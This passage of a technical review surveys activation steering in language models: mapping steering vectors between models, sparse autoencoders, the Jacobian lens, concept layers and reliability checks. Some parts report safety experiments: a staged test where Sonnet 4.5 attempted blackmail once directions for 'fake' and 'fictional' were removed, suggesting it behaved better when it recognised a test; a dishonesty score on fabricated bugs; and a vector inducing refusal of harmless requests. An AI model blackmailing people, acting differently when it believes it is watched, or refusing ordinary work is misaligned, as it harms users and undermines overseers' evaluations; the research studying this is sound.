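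A mapped vector can work even when its cosine similarity with the subject model's own vector is near zero or negative, so rejecting vectors on that basis could discard useful ones. The sentiment vectors from Llama and Qwen had cosine similarities of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own vector, yet they had 72% and 70% of its effect. Most of Gemma's difference vector apparently lies along directions that have little to do with sentiment.

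### A rotation fitted on words

Murphy and Brostow fitted their maps on words instead of sentences. They represented each word by its J-lens vector, the direction at a layer that most raises the model's tendency to produce that word. Any two models with a shared vocabulary then have one pair of matching vectors per word. They fitted a rotation on 6,000 of these pairs and tested it on 300 words that shared no stem with the words used for fitting. They did this for 56 ordered pairs of models from different families, with roughly 1 to 13 billion parameters.

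Murphy and Brostow's figure of 92% compares the rotation with the best linear map, a ridge regression, not with the subject model's own vector. The figure is based on the side effects of steering. For example, steering a model toward "dog" also raises the probability of "puppy" more than that of "carburetor". They recorded how the probabilities of 2,499 other words changed, once with the mapped vector and once with the subject model's own, and computed the rank correlation between the two sets of changes. In late layers, the correlation was 0.72 for the rotation and 0.78 for ridge regression, a ratio of 0.92. In the middle layers, the correlations were 0.78 and 0.85, which give the same ratio.

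A rotation can have most of the best linear map's effect even when both maps do badly. Murphy and Brostow also rotated word vectors from language models into image classifiers that had never seen text. The rotation had 84% of the ridge map's effect, but the ridge map had only 27% of the effect of the classifier's own vector, so the rotation had only 23%.

The main effect did carry over almost completely between language models. In late layers, the rotated vector and the ridge-mapped vector each raised the log-probability of the target word by 17.6 on average, compared with 17.3 for the subject model's own vector. In the middle layers, the target became the most likely of 2,500 candidate words in 95.5% of cases with the rotation, 91.7% with ridge regression and 98.2% with the model's own vector. The rotation is slightly better than ridge regression at producing the intended word but slightly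 worse at reproducing the vector's side effects.

A rise of 17.6 in log-probability multiplies the probability by about 44 million. Murphy and Brostow added a vector about as long as a typical activation at almost every token. At that strength, even a vector with a sizeable error can put the target word first, so near-perfect scores don't show that the mapped direction is almost exact. The correlation of 0.72 to 0.78 for the other words is probably a better measure of how similar the two directions are.

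The rotation does worse than ridge regression mostly because the same kind of variation can be large in one model and small in another. Murphy and Brostow corrected for this by evening out the variation in the source vectors, rotating them, and then applying the subject model's scales. The correlation rose to 0.77 in late layers and 0.84 in middle layers, almost the same as for ridge regression. The correction uses only the vectors that the rotation already needs, so it would be easy to try with an atlas.

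Directions for behaviours lost more of their effect when transferred than directions for words did. Murphy and Brostow computed vectors for seven personality traits in four instruction-tuned models and moved them between models with rotations fitted on each model's activations for 6,000 words. On average, the mapped vectors had 57% of the effect of the receiving model's own trait vectors (95% confidence interval 38 to 78%).

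They also steered pairs of models toward the same word, each with its own J-lens vector, and compared the changes in other words between the two models. The correlation was only 0.44 to 0.51, so side effects in the source model poorly predict those in the subject model, even for a single word.

### The text used to fit the map

The choice of text can matter more than the choice of map. Armstrong and colleagues fitted ridge regression maps between 11 instruction-tuned models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Among other directions, they moved one for refusal, which makes a model turn down even harmless requests when they add it to the activations. They measured

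recovery = (refusals with the mapped vector − refusals without steering) / (refusals with the model's own vector − refusals without steering)

For example, if the model's own vector raises refusals of harmless requests from 2% to 82% and the mapped vector raises them from 2% to 42%, the increases are 80 and 40 percentage points, so recovery is 40 / 80, or 50%. The study used the same strength for both vectors and averaged over 100 ordered pairs of models.

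| Text used to fit the map | Recovery |
|---|---|
| 600 maths problems | 2% |
| 5,400 questions from nine subject areas | 54% |
| The same questions plus harmful and harmless requests from other datasets | 88% |
| The same questions plus 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests | 102% |

Random directions of the same size recovered about 1%, so the effect is specific to the refusal direction. When requests were added to the fitting text, the sizes of the two models hardly mattered. A direction from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters steered one with 70 billion at 101% recovery, which agrees with Huang and colleagues' result for small models steering large ones.

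Armstrong and colleagues explain the pattern by coverage, meaning how much of a direction lies where the fitting text varies. The map retains a share e / (e + k) of a direction's component along each axis of variation in the source model, where e is the total squared variation in the fitting text along that axis and k is the ridge regression penalty. For example, if a steering vector is (0.6, 0.8), k is 1, and e is 99 on the first axis and 1 on the second, the shares are 0.99 and 0.5, which leave (0.59, 0.40). This vector has a length of 0.72, compared with 1 for the original, so the coverage score is 0.72.

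Recovery averaged 99% when the score for the refusal direction was at least 0.95, and 4% when the score was below 0.8. Maths problems don't differ in whether a model should refuse them, so a map fitted on them can't capture the subject model's refusal direction.

The text used to fit a map may cover the right subject but have the wrong form. The 5,400 questions used for fitting included 600 from a science exam dataset, but the map recovered only 16% of the benefit of a direction for picking correct answers on that dataset. That direction is applied to a question followed by a possible answer, and the fitting text contained only questions. Adding unlabelled answer options to the fitting text raised recovery to 88%.

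Coverage also explains earlier reports that maps between models fail outside the subject area they were fitted on. Armstrong and colleagues fitted maps on one area at a time and tested each on the other eight. In 90% of these tests, the map predicted worse than guessing the average activation for the new area. A single map fitted on all nine areas did about as well overall as the nine specialised ones.

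The 102% result doesn't count as steering without labelled concept data in the sense used here. The map uses no labels, but someone had to choose harmful and harmless requests for it. The same 32 requests are enough to build a refusal vector directly in the subject model, which Armstrong and colleagues did, with 97% recovery. The 54% result from general questions is the relevant one for a method that avoids concept texts, though its source vector still came from labelled requests. An atlas would replace those labels, but it would not supply the coverage of the concept that the harmful and harmless requests gave the map.

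Puri and colleagues fitted their map on 500,000 varied sentences, which should cover common topics such as gardening far better than 5,400 questions would. The sentences may not cover a rare concept, but an engineer can check this in advance. Computing the score requires only the direction and the source model's activations on the fitting text, so the engineer should be able to compute a version of it for each atlas query. A low score would be a reason to add more varied text before concluding that the feature descriptions are at fault.

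When the fitting text can't be improved, choosing the source model carefully helps. Armstrong and colleagues replaced the subject model's activations on ordinary questions with activations mapped from each source model, and measured how much this changed the subject model's next-token probabilities. Taking each subject model's vector from the source that caused the smallest change raised average recovery from 54% to 67%. Always choosing the best source would have raised it to 80%.

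### Dictionaries trained on several models

Universal SAEs and SPARC learn one set of features for several models, but they deal mainly with models that process images, so they offer little evidence about steering text. A crosscoder applies the same idea to language models. It resembles an SAE, but each feature has a direction in each of two models, and it is trained to reconstruct both models' activations on the same text. Transferring a feature from one model to the other then only requires looking up its direction in the second model.

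Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, trained a crosscoder with 131,072 features on the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They used 100 million pairs of activations and matched up stretches of text where the two models' tokens differ. Unlike max-pooling, this matching keeps each feature's position in the text.

To check that the shared features meant the same thing in both models, they transferred persona vectors for evil, sycophantic and hallucinating behaviour from Llama to Qwen. They had computed these vectors in Llama without the crosscoder. For each vector, they found the shared features whose Llama directions were most similar to it, then averaged those features' Qwen directions, giving more weight to the more similar features.

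No single feature matched a persona closely. The highest cosine similarity was 0.38 for sycophancy, 0.35 for evil and 0.26 for hallucination. Still, steering Qwen with the converted sycophancy vector produced replies much like those of the steered Llama. This shows that the behaviour can transfer between models, but the evidence is example replies, so it can't be compared with the percentages from the other studies.

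A persona vector seems to combine many features, each only weakly related to it. This supports building atlas queries from several features and suggests that queries for behaviours may need more features than queries for topics.

Jiralerspong and Bricken also reserved 5% of the dictionary to look for features that only one model has. One example is a feature in Llama for American exceptionalism. They used a separately fitted linear map to carry such features to the other model, and a language model rated how similar the steered texts were. The lowest rating was the most common. A better map wouldn't fix this, because the subject model may have no matching direction. An atlas has the same limit, since a well-described feature in Gemma doesn't guarantee that the concept exists in the model to be steered.

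The main drawback of a shared dictionary is that each new model requires training on a very large number of paired activations, whereas a Procrustes map needs far less text and computation. Someone still has to describe the crosscoder's features.

### Why the results differ

The table compares how much of the subject model's own steering effect each mapped vector achieved. It leaves out maps fitted on texts chosen for the concept.

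| Study | Fitted on | What they moved | Share of own vector's effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puri and colleagues | 500,000 sentences | Ten concepts, mostly topics | 85% |
| Sadeghi and Becker | 12,800 texts | Truthfulness | 44–69% |
| Sadeghi and Becker | 12,800 texts | Sentiment | 65–93% |
| Murphy and Brostow | 6,000 words | 300 other words | About 100% |
| Murphy and Brostow | 6,000 words | Seven personality traits | 57% |
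| Armstrong and colleagues | 5,400 questions | Refusal | 54% |

Words and topics transfer almost fully, while behaviours lose about half of their effect. This could be because the fitting data covers behaviours less well. The 300 test words are similar in kind to the 6,000 words used for fitting, and general sentences often mention things like gardens and dogs, but sycophantic replies and refusals are rare in both. If this explanation is right, fitting on more varied text, including conversations, would raise the figures for behaviours, and the text wouldn't need labels.

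Steering strength is another possible explanation, because strong pushes can hide errors in a direction and the studies with the highest shares used them. Armstrong and colleagues' figure for refusal also depends on strength. It is 54% at the strength they chose for each model, but 67% averaged over the whole range they tried. These results can't separate the two explanations, because the studies that steered words used strong pushes and the study with the gentlest pushes steered only attitudes and behaviours.

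According to Armstrong and colleagues, Syed (2026) mapped a direction for misaligned behaviour between four model families and found that it changed the models' behaviour, but that random directions changed it about as much. Without the random directions for comparison, the transfer would have looked successful. Studies should therefore always compare a mapped vector with a random one of the same size, particularly for behaviours that many kinds of disturbance can trigger.

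The atlas's type of map also lacks a strict steering test. Sadeghi and Becker tried a Procrustes map only for probes. It did about as well as ridge regression in 10 of 12 comparisons and clearly worse in the other two, which moved sentiment into Gemma. Murphy and Brostow steered with rotations, but only with strong pushes. Steering with both kinds of map at the same small disturbance, on topics as well as behaviours, would show how much of the atlas's 85% depends on that experiment's conditions.

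## Getting named directions without a second model

Transferring a direction for a behaviour from one model to another can lose about half its effect. An engineer can avoid that loss by finding a named direction inside the subject model. Methods for doing this differ mainly in whether the names come from descriptions of SAE features, the model's own vocabulary, or labels that the developer added to the training text.

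### Training an SAE on the subject model

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, showed that SAEs work on a large commercial model. They trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

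To steer, they clamped a feature, which means holding its value at a fixed level:

steered activation = activation + (target value − current value) × feature direction

Suppose a feature's highest observed value is 5 and an engineer clamps it to ten times that, or 50. Clamping adds 48 times the feature's direction at a token where its value is 2, and 50 times the direction at a token where its value is 0. Steering by adding λ times the direction would instead add the same amount at every token.

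Clamping the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum made Claude describe itself as the bridge. Other features changed how the model interpreted its input. One is active on many kinds of programming errors, such as misspelled variable names and division by zero, but not on misspellings in English prose. Clamping it to three times its maximum made Claude report an error in a correct program, and clamping it to minus five times its maximum made Claude give the output of a faulty program as if the bug weren't there. Turning up an addition feature made Claude say that a function multiplying 1 by 2 returned 3, and explain that the function computed a sum.

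These are individual outputs for features with clear meanings, so they don't show how often a randomly chosen feature would steer well. In the largest SAE, about 65% of the features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, compared with 2% in the smallest. That left the largest SAE with about 12 million usable features for one layer of one model.

AxBench, the benchmark that Arad and colleagues later used, compared steering methods on Gemma 2 models in early 2025. Prompting did best, followed by fine-tuning. SAE steering did worse than a plain difference of means.

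The choice of features was part of the problem, but SAE steering still performed far worse than prompting even with Arad and colleagues' filter for features that affect the output. The ranking also depends on the task. In *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, steering beat prompting on most kinds of question. The main drawback remains that an SAE must be trained and described for each model.

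### A direction for every word

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., July 2026) introduced a method that needs less compute, the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It gives every token in a model's vocabulary its own direction at each layer.

It starts from the way a model scores words. Each word w has an output vector u, and apart from a normalisation step, the word's score is the product of u and the final activation. Now suppose we add a small vector δ at an earlier layer. The later layers turn it into a change of about Jδ in the final activation. The matrix J, called the Jacobian, contains the rate at which each number in the final activation changes with each number at the earlier layer. The word's score therefore changes by

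u · (Jδ) = (Jᵀu) · δ

Among all pushes of the same length, the one along Jᵀu raises the score most.

J varies from text to text, because the later layers respond differently in different contexts. Gurnee and colleagues average it over the positions in 1,000 ordinary texts of 128 tokens each, and count effects on later tokens as well as the current one:

J-lens vector of w = (average J)ᵀu

Averaging keeps a direction's general tendency to produce a word and removes much of what is specific to one text. The model already has an output vector for every token, so each direction has a name and nobody needs to collect texts about the concept.

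For example, take a model with two numbers per activation, and let the average Jacobian be

J = (2, 0)
  (1, 1)

If the output vector for "dog" is (1, 1), its J-lens vector is (2 × 1 + 1 × 1, 0 × 1 + 1 × 1) = (3, 1). The logit lens, an older method, skips J and uses (1, 1) directly. This works reasonably well in late layers, where little processing remains, but less well in earlier ones.

The same calculation predicts side effects. Murphy and Brostow point out that a small push toward one word changes another word's score in proportion to the dot product of their J-lens vectors. If "dog" has the vector (3, 1), "puppy" has (2, 0) and "carburetor" has (0, 2), pushing along the "dog" vector raises "dog" by 3 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 10 units, "puppy" by 6 and "carburetor" by 2. Before generating any text, an engineer could list the words a direction will promote, though the prediction becomes less accurate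 as the push grows.

Most of the computation goes into backward passes, which trace effects back through the network. Each text requires one pass for every number in the activation, so 4,096 numbers and 1,000 texts require about 4.1 million passes, which can run in batches. Far fewer texts may be enough, since a J-lens computed from ten texts did better than the older lenses in Gurnee and colleagues' tests. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) announced a release of the code and an online demonstration for open models.

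### What happened when Anthropic changed the activations

Gurnee and colleagues steer by adding a multiple of a J-lens vector, but most of their measurements come from swapping two concepts. They work out how much of each concept's vector the activation contains, exchange the two amounts and leave everything else alone. If the vectors for "spider" and "ant" are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), an activation of (5, 1, 7) becomes (1, 5, 7). When the two vectors aren't perpendicular, a pseudoinverse, a kind of matrix inverse, separates their shares:

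V = the matrix with the two J-lens vectors as columns
c = V⁺h
new activation = h + V(c with its two entries exchanged − c)

One prompt was about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. Swapping "spider" for "ant" in the model's internal representations changed the answer from 8 to 6, although neither word appeared in the prompt or the answer. Across 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the intended new answer in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

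A wider test used 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers. Replacing "France" with "China", for instance, should change the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. The swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when its strength was doubled. It mostly failed where the original concept's J-lens vector was only weakly present, which was common for number words.

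A further experiment comes closer to comparing J-lens vectors with ordinary steering vectors. Gurnee and colleagues made an ordinary vector for each concept by recording Sonnet 4.5's activation after the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the concept, then subtracting the average for 100 other concepts. They split each vector into a combination of 16 J-lens vectors, which held only 6 to 7% of the variance, and a remainder. They then asked the model to think of an item in a category and name it, and used each kind of vector, at equal size, to swap in a different item. The new item reached the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials with the J-lens vectors themselves, 59% with the J-lens part of the ordinary vectors, and 5% with the remainder.

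This test favours the J-lens because success meant raising a particular word, which is what J-lens vectors are built to do. The questions with an unspoken step are fairer because the answer differs from the swapped word. On those questions, J-lens vectors succeeded in 60% of trials, the J-lens part of a vector built from example prompts in 61%, and the remainder in 28%. So the remainder, which is most of an ordinary concept vector, seems to contribute only a little to this kind of answer.

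The effect also depends on the task. The researchers showed Sonnet 4.5 eight passages and, while it read a question about each one, swapped the direction for the passage's language with the direction for another language. After a swap from Spanish to French, the model named French as the language and Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Pushing toward the name of a style or language may therefore change what a model says about its writing without changing the writing itself. This is worth testing for "formal" or "polite", because the experiment intervened only on the question tokens, not during generation.

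The directions for a group of words can together affect a model's behaviour. The researchers trained Haiku 4.5 to give principled reflections when someone interrupted its work, which also lowered its dishonesty score on a test about fabricated software bugs from 0.25 to 0.07. When they then removed the directions for 176 words related to ethics and reflection, such as "honestly" and "truth", the score rose to 0.22. The same removal left the untrained model's score at 0.25. Most of the improvement therefore depended on these directions, but the experiment does not show that adding them would make a model honest.

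In transfer tests done outside Anthropic, Murphy and Brostow also steered open language models with the models' own J-lens vectors. This nearly always made the target word the most likely of the candidates. But they steered strongly and measured only word probabilities, so we can't tell much from the results about whether a longer text would stay fluent and on topic.

### What the reviewers doubted

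*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) contains responses Anthropic invited from outside experts. Much of it discusses the comparison with the brain in the original paper's title. In global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when it enters a shared channel that many parts of the brain can use. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory, found close parallels but also clear differences. The model lacks the brain's sustained feedback loops, and its "workspace" consists of directions spread over ordinary units instead of a dedicated population of cells. Steering doesn't depend on whether the comparison holds, because it only requires the directions to have the right effects.

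Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reproduced several of the findings on Qwen 3.6 27B with a J-lens computed from only 25 texts, and found the evidence for unspoken intermediate steps convincing. But in the same collection, Nanda raised the more practical concern that a J-lens vector only approximates the direction the model uses. The error adds some noise when we read activations, but when we steer, we also push along the error, and removing a vector may leave much of the concept in place.

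Nanda also questioned an experiment on a staged scenario that tempts Sonnet 4.5 to commit blackmail. The model never did so in 180 runs. After the researchers removed the directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, and the share of runs in which it wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that awareness of the test had contributed to the good behaviour. Nanda objects that the intervention may only stop the model from writing those words, which would change the rest of its reasoning. The same problem affects any steering experiment with long outputs, because an early change in wording can have large effects later.

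In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) found that the method favours "coherent" directions, along which small changes grow as processing continues and have consistent effects across positions. This makes sense because the method takes an average, and effects that point in different ways in different texts cancel out. The J-lens would therefore probably miss directions like the copying features that Hoang and colleagues studied, which promote a different word in every text.

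The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) is more positive about steering. It describes J-lens vectors as useful for changing a model's behaviour and the older lenses as largely useless for this. Gurnee and colleagues' own comparison favours the J-lens less strongly. Swaps along J-lens vectors worked substantially more often than swaps along logit-lens vectors, but the logit lens is still a sensible baseline, as it needs no computation beyond reading the output vectors.

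### Concepts that one word can't name

The biggest limit for steering is that the J-lens only has vectors for single tokens in the model's vocabulary. "Photosynthesis" takes several tokens in Claude's vocabulary, so the J-lens has a vector for "phot" but none for the whole word. For "blackmail", it has only the vector for "black", which also begins many other words. Phrases such as "reluctant to admit mistakes" have no vector. An ambiguous word such as "bank" has one vector for both its financial and river meanings.

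An engineer can combine the vectors of several related words, as with atlas features in a query. This doesn't require reading feature descriptions, but the words together must still identify the right concept. The ethics experiment shows that a large group of words can affect behaviour, though Gurnee and colleagues chose those words after seeing which ones became more active in training.

They also propose a "template lens" for longer words. For each of about 12,700 common words, Claude writes short passages that end just before the word would appear. If μ_w is the average activation at the end of these passages, μ the average over all words and Σ the covariance, the word's vector is

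t = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ_w − μ)

where λ is a small constant rather than a steering strength. Swapping the template vector for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven changed the answer about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. In a test with 112 swaps, the J-lens worked much less often when the concept took several tokens, while the template lens did about as well as it did for single tokens.

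This solves the vocabulary problem by bringing back labelled concept data, because Claude writes the passages for a chosen word. Each word also takes a few hundred runs of the model. The formula is a covariance-corrected difference, which Sadeghi and Becker found better for detecting a concept than for steering toward it. The template lens does well at swaps, but its vectors may not be the best ones for open-ended generation. The uncorrected difference, μ_w − μ, would be easy to try because it can be computed from the same passages.

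### Models that learn named concepts during training

All the methods so far search for directions in a finished model. The company Guide Labs instead builds the named directions into the model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's 8-billion-parameter model Steerling-8B, which has a concept layer between the main network and the final scoring of words.

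The concept layer writes the activation as a sum. If e₁, e₂ and so on are the directions of the concepts and a₁, a₂ and so on are how active they are, then

h = a₁e₁ + a₂e₂ + … + the rest

A word with output vector u gets the score u · h, so each concept's contribution can be read off exactly:

score = a₁(u · e₁) + a₂(u · e₂) + … + (u · the rest)

Suppose u · e is 0.5 for the word "soil" and the direction for gardening. Raising the concept's activity by 6 then adds 3 to the score of "soil". This multiplies the probability of "soil", relative to that of a word gardening doesn't affect, by exp(3), or about 20. If another concept adds only 0.25 per unit to the score of its main word, it needs an increase of 12 for the same effect. An engineer can therefore calculate a suitable strength for each concept before generating any text. In an ordinary model, later layers would change the effect in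 ways that are hard to predict.

The calculation covers only one step of generation, and the word chosen in that step affects the next. A change made in this layer adds the same amounts to the word scores in every context, because no further layers process it. This makes the effect predictable, but the effect may adapt less to the sentence than that of a change made in the middle of the network.

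The names come from labels made with Guide Labs' system, Atlas, which is unrelated to the concept atlas of Puri and colleagues. Atlas extracted hundreds of millions of free-form tags from millions of documents and merged them into more than 33,000 concepts. It then trained an annotator that labelled over 1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and academic writing in chunks. The model's concept layer was trained to predict these labels. A separate part of the model handles information that the labels don't cover, and the directions in that part have no names. Someone who wants to steer along one of the listed concepts needs no labelled data, because Guide Labs has already made the labels. For a concept outside the list, they have to find a direction some other way.

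The published steering test appears in Nguyen's *Steering Interpretable Language Models* (2026). Steerling is a diffusion model, which starts from masked positions and fills them in over several steps. Nguyen adds the concept's direction only at positions that are still masked, so the steering weakens as the model fills in the text. To suppress a concept, Nguyen removes its contribution in the concept layer. Without steering, the prompt "Things to know before you start" led to advice about installing computer games, and adding different concepts changed the subject.

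Nguyen tested 100 concepts on 20 prompts each, with a language model as judge:

| | Concept score | Quality score | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.015 | 1.633 | 0.029 |
| Steered | 0.783 | 1.371 | 0.997 |

Steering kept 84% of the quality score. The quality scores go above 1, so the harmonic mean of 0.997 is weaker evidence than Nguyen suggests that concept and quality both remain high. If the scale ends at 2, as in AxBench, the steered texts got about 39% of the maximum concept score. The table compares steering only with no steering, so it can't show whether the concept layer works better than an ordinary steering vector in a similar model.

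Madsen and colleagues argue that the concept layer has only minor drawbacks. It makes up 4% of the parameters, a share that would fall below 1% in the largest models. In training runs covering a thousandfold range of computing power, the layer reduced performance slightly, and the loss did not grow with scale. Steerling came within about 10% of the average benchmark results of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. All of these figures, like the steering scores, come from Guide Labs. An independent comparison using the same judge, concepts and prompts would be more informative, especially if it included an otherwise identical model without the concept layer.

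### Finding an effect before naming it

It is also possible to search for directions without having any concept in mind. *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, a 2024 project, looks for vectors that change a model's processing as much as possible. In simplified form, it chooses a vector θ that maximises

the total difference between steered and unsteered activations at a later layer, with the length of θ fixed at R

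The search starts from a random vector θ, added at an early layer, and adjusts it step by step. It needs as little as one prompt. Different starting points lead to different vectors, and requiring the vectors to be perpendicular makes them more varied. If the vector's length R is too small, the text doesn't change, and if it is too large, the text becomes incoherent. Many examples had a range in between where the text stayed fluent and changed in meaning. Random vectors of the same length mostly just reworded the text, if they changed it at all.

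One search on a single arithmetic problem found a vector that made the small model Qwen-1.8B work step by step. Its accuracy on other problems of the same kind rose from 11% to 63%. Another vector made a larger Qwen model answer ambiguous questions, such as how to mine for diamonds, as if they were about a fantasy game.

Someone still has to read the outputs and decide what each vector does, and most of the 32 vectors in the fantasy-game search did nothing interesting. The method is therefore better suited to finding behaviours that nobody thought to look for than to finding a direction for a chosen concept such as gardening. The J-lens could help name the vectors, since Gurnee and colleagues' method for splitting up an activation also works on a steering vector and returns a short list of words. The list would only suggest a name, and someone would still need to test the vector on new prompts.

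### Fine-tuning, and strengths that depend on the context

Fine-tuning needs no direction because it trains the model, or a small addition to it, on examples of the desired output. In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026) compared fine-tuning with steering when examples are scarce, using four instruction-tuned models and 11 tasks, including step-by-step mathematics, translation and answering programming questions in C++.

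Their method, CLAS, keeps the steering direction d fixed but calculates the strength from the activation h with a learned vector c and a constant b:

steered activation = h + (c · h + b)d

With c = (0.5, 0) and b = 1, the activation (4, −3) gets a strength of 3, while (−2, 1) gets 0 and stays unchanged. A fixed λ would apply the same strength to both. Varying the strength let the researchers make one part of a reply more positive and another more negative without disturbing the reply's format.

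Each direction came from 50 to 200 labelled prompts, and each strength rule from ten example completions. CLAS beat steering with a fixed strength in nearly every case, and matched or beat LoRA and ReFT, two methods that train small additions to a frozen model. Ten examples are very few for fine-tuning, so the ranking could change with more data. The researchers also limited LoRA and ReFT to their smallest form to make the comparison even.

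On several tasks, CLAS worked even with random directions, though usually less well. The learned strengths can therefore produce some of the effect on their own, so good results with CLAS are only weak evidence that a direction represents the intended concept. CLAS could be combined with a J-lens vector or an SAE feature, but it uses ten completions that show the desired behaviour, which would reintroduce a small amount of labelled data.

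### What each route needs, and when to use a prompt

| Route | Weights | Training | Labels | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowed atlas | Yes | Only a map between the models | Descriptions of the atlas's features | Yes, with its own SAE |
| Own SAE | Yes | An SAE for each layer used | Descriptions of the features | Only to describe features |
| J-lens | Yes | None, but many backward passes | None beyond the vocabulary | No |
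| Concept layer | Yes | The whole model | Over 1 trillion labelled tokens | An annotator, during training |
| Unsupervised search | Yes | A short search for each vector | A name for each useful vector | No |
| Fine-tuning | Yes | The model or a small addition | Example outputs | No |
| Prompt | No | None | None | No |

The J-lens is the obvious method to try first when a single common word names the concept. An SAE is worth the effort if someone has already trained one for the model, or if the concept has no short name and many people will use the features. A concept layer helps only people who can choose their model or train a new one.

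A prompt is usually better than any of these when the model is instruction-tuned and the request is easy to put into words. It takes no preparation, works without access to the weights, and lets the model fit the concept to the context. AxBench supports prompting for the concepts it tests. Hsu and colleagues' results don't contradict this, because their test prompts deliberately leave out the task, so the results don't show how well a direct instruction would have worked.

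Steering has a clearer advantage where instructions work badly. A base model such as Steerling-8B hasn't learned to follow them. Users can also write text that overrides a system prompt, and telling a model not to think about something can bring the subject up. In Gurnee and colleagues' tests, a concept appeared in the J-lens readout about as often when the model was told not to think about it as when the concept was only mentioned. Steering strength can also be adjusted in small steps, but a fair test should still include a prompt whose wording received as much effort as the choice of λ.

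## Checking reliability and side effects

A direction that raises the average score may still have no effect on some inputs and lower the score on others. It may also produce the concept reliably but make the model worse at maths or change which requests it refuses. Raising λ can help with inputs that don't respond, but it makes score drops and side effects worse, so an engineer needs to identify the problem first.

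### Why the average isn't enough

Suppose steering toward honesty raises the honest answer's score by 3 on six prompts, changes nothing on one and lowers the score by 2 on three. The average change is (6 × 3 + 0 − 3 × 2) / 10 = 1.2. If the effects grow in proportion to λ, doubling λ raises the average to 2.4 but lowers the score by 4 on the last three prompts. An engineer who tunes λ using only the average would choose the larger value without noticing that it makes the results on those three prompts worse.

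Ordinary steering vectors often shift a model's behavior the wrong way on individual inputs. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) called such inputs "anti-steerable" and found that they made up almost half of many of the datasets with the most varied results. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) found a positive average effect even though 29 to 43% of samples moved the wrong way.

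In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), steering at normal strengths had little effect on about a quarter of prompts. A strength of 8 shifted the answer scores on almost all of those prompts, but often made the text incoherent or off topic.

Steering can have little effect on the inputs where it would help most. Sadeghi and Becker used each model's own steering vector to push it toward answering "I don't know" to factual questions. They classed a wrong answer as uncertain if the model repeated it at most twice in five further samples, and as confident if the model repeated it at least four times. Steering increased the share of uncertain errors that became "I don't know" by 44 percentage points in Llama, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma, but the increases for confident errors were only 5, 4 and 2 points. Steering also replaced some correct answers with "I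 don't know" (7, 3 and 1 points).

Good results on one dataset are also a poor guide to results on another. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) moved vectors between datasets. A moved vector's effect on the new dataset was related to how well that dataset's own vector worked there, but not to how well the moved vector had worked on its original dataset. One of the models, Qwen 3.5 9B, showed no effect.

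### Directions with the wrong sign

Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, studied single attention heads in three models. In some heads, texts with a concept scored clearly higher along a direction than texts without it, but adding that direction made the model show the concept less.

To find these heads without generating text, they steered one head and watched later heads that also detect the concept:

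response = average change in the later head's concept score / standard deviation of that score without steering

A later head's response to steering is the average change in its score divided by the score's normal standard deviation. If steering lowers the score by 2 on average and the standard deviation is 4, the response is −0.5. When most responses are negative, the direction probably needs its sign flipped. This correction improved a standard method, which steers the heads that best detect the concept, in 27 of 30 experiments, with gains from 0.9% to 138%.

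A mapped direction could have the same fault even if it ranks sentences well, because ranking is also a form of detection. The correction relies on labelled texts to find each head's direction. With an atlas, an engineer might instead map the same query into a later layer and check whether steering moves that layer's activations toward the mapped direction. Torop and colleagues didn't test this, and they steered heads instead of the residual stream, so trying both signs of λ on real prompts is still the simplest check.

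### Predicting which directions will steer

Knowing whether a direction will steer before generating any text would save work. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, looked for a way to predict this in six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using 38 multiple-choice datasets about personas, truthfulness and safety. They measured steerability as the rate at which the average gap between the scores of the wanted and unwanted answers grows with λ. If the gap rises by 2 whenever λ rises by 1, steerability is 2.

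The best predictor was the signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the length of the steering vector v with the spread of the texts around their averages:

signal-to-noise ratio = ‖v‖² / (total variance of texts with the concept + total variance of texts without it)

The toy wedding vector from the beginning, (2, −1, 0), has a squared length of 5. The total variance is 2 among the wedding texts and 2 among the others, so the ratio is 5 / (2 + 2) = 1.25.

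| Measure | What it describes | Correlation with steerability, by model |
|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | Distance between the two averages, relative to the spread | 0.69–0.82 |
| Mean alignment | How closely each pair's difference follows the vector | 0.63–0.82 |
| Manifold capacity | How few random dimensions are enough to separate the two groups | 0.47–0.76 |
| Intrinsic dimension | How many dimensions the pair differences occupy | 0.16–0.39 |

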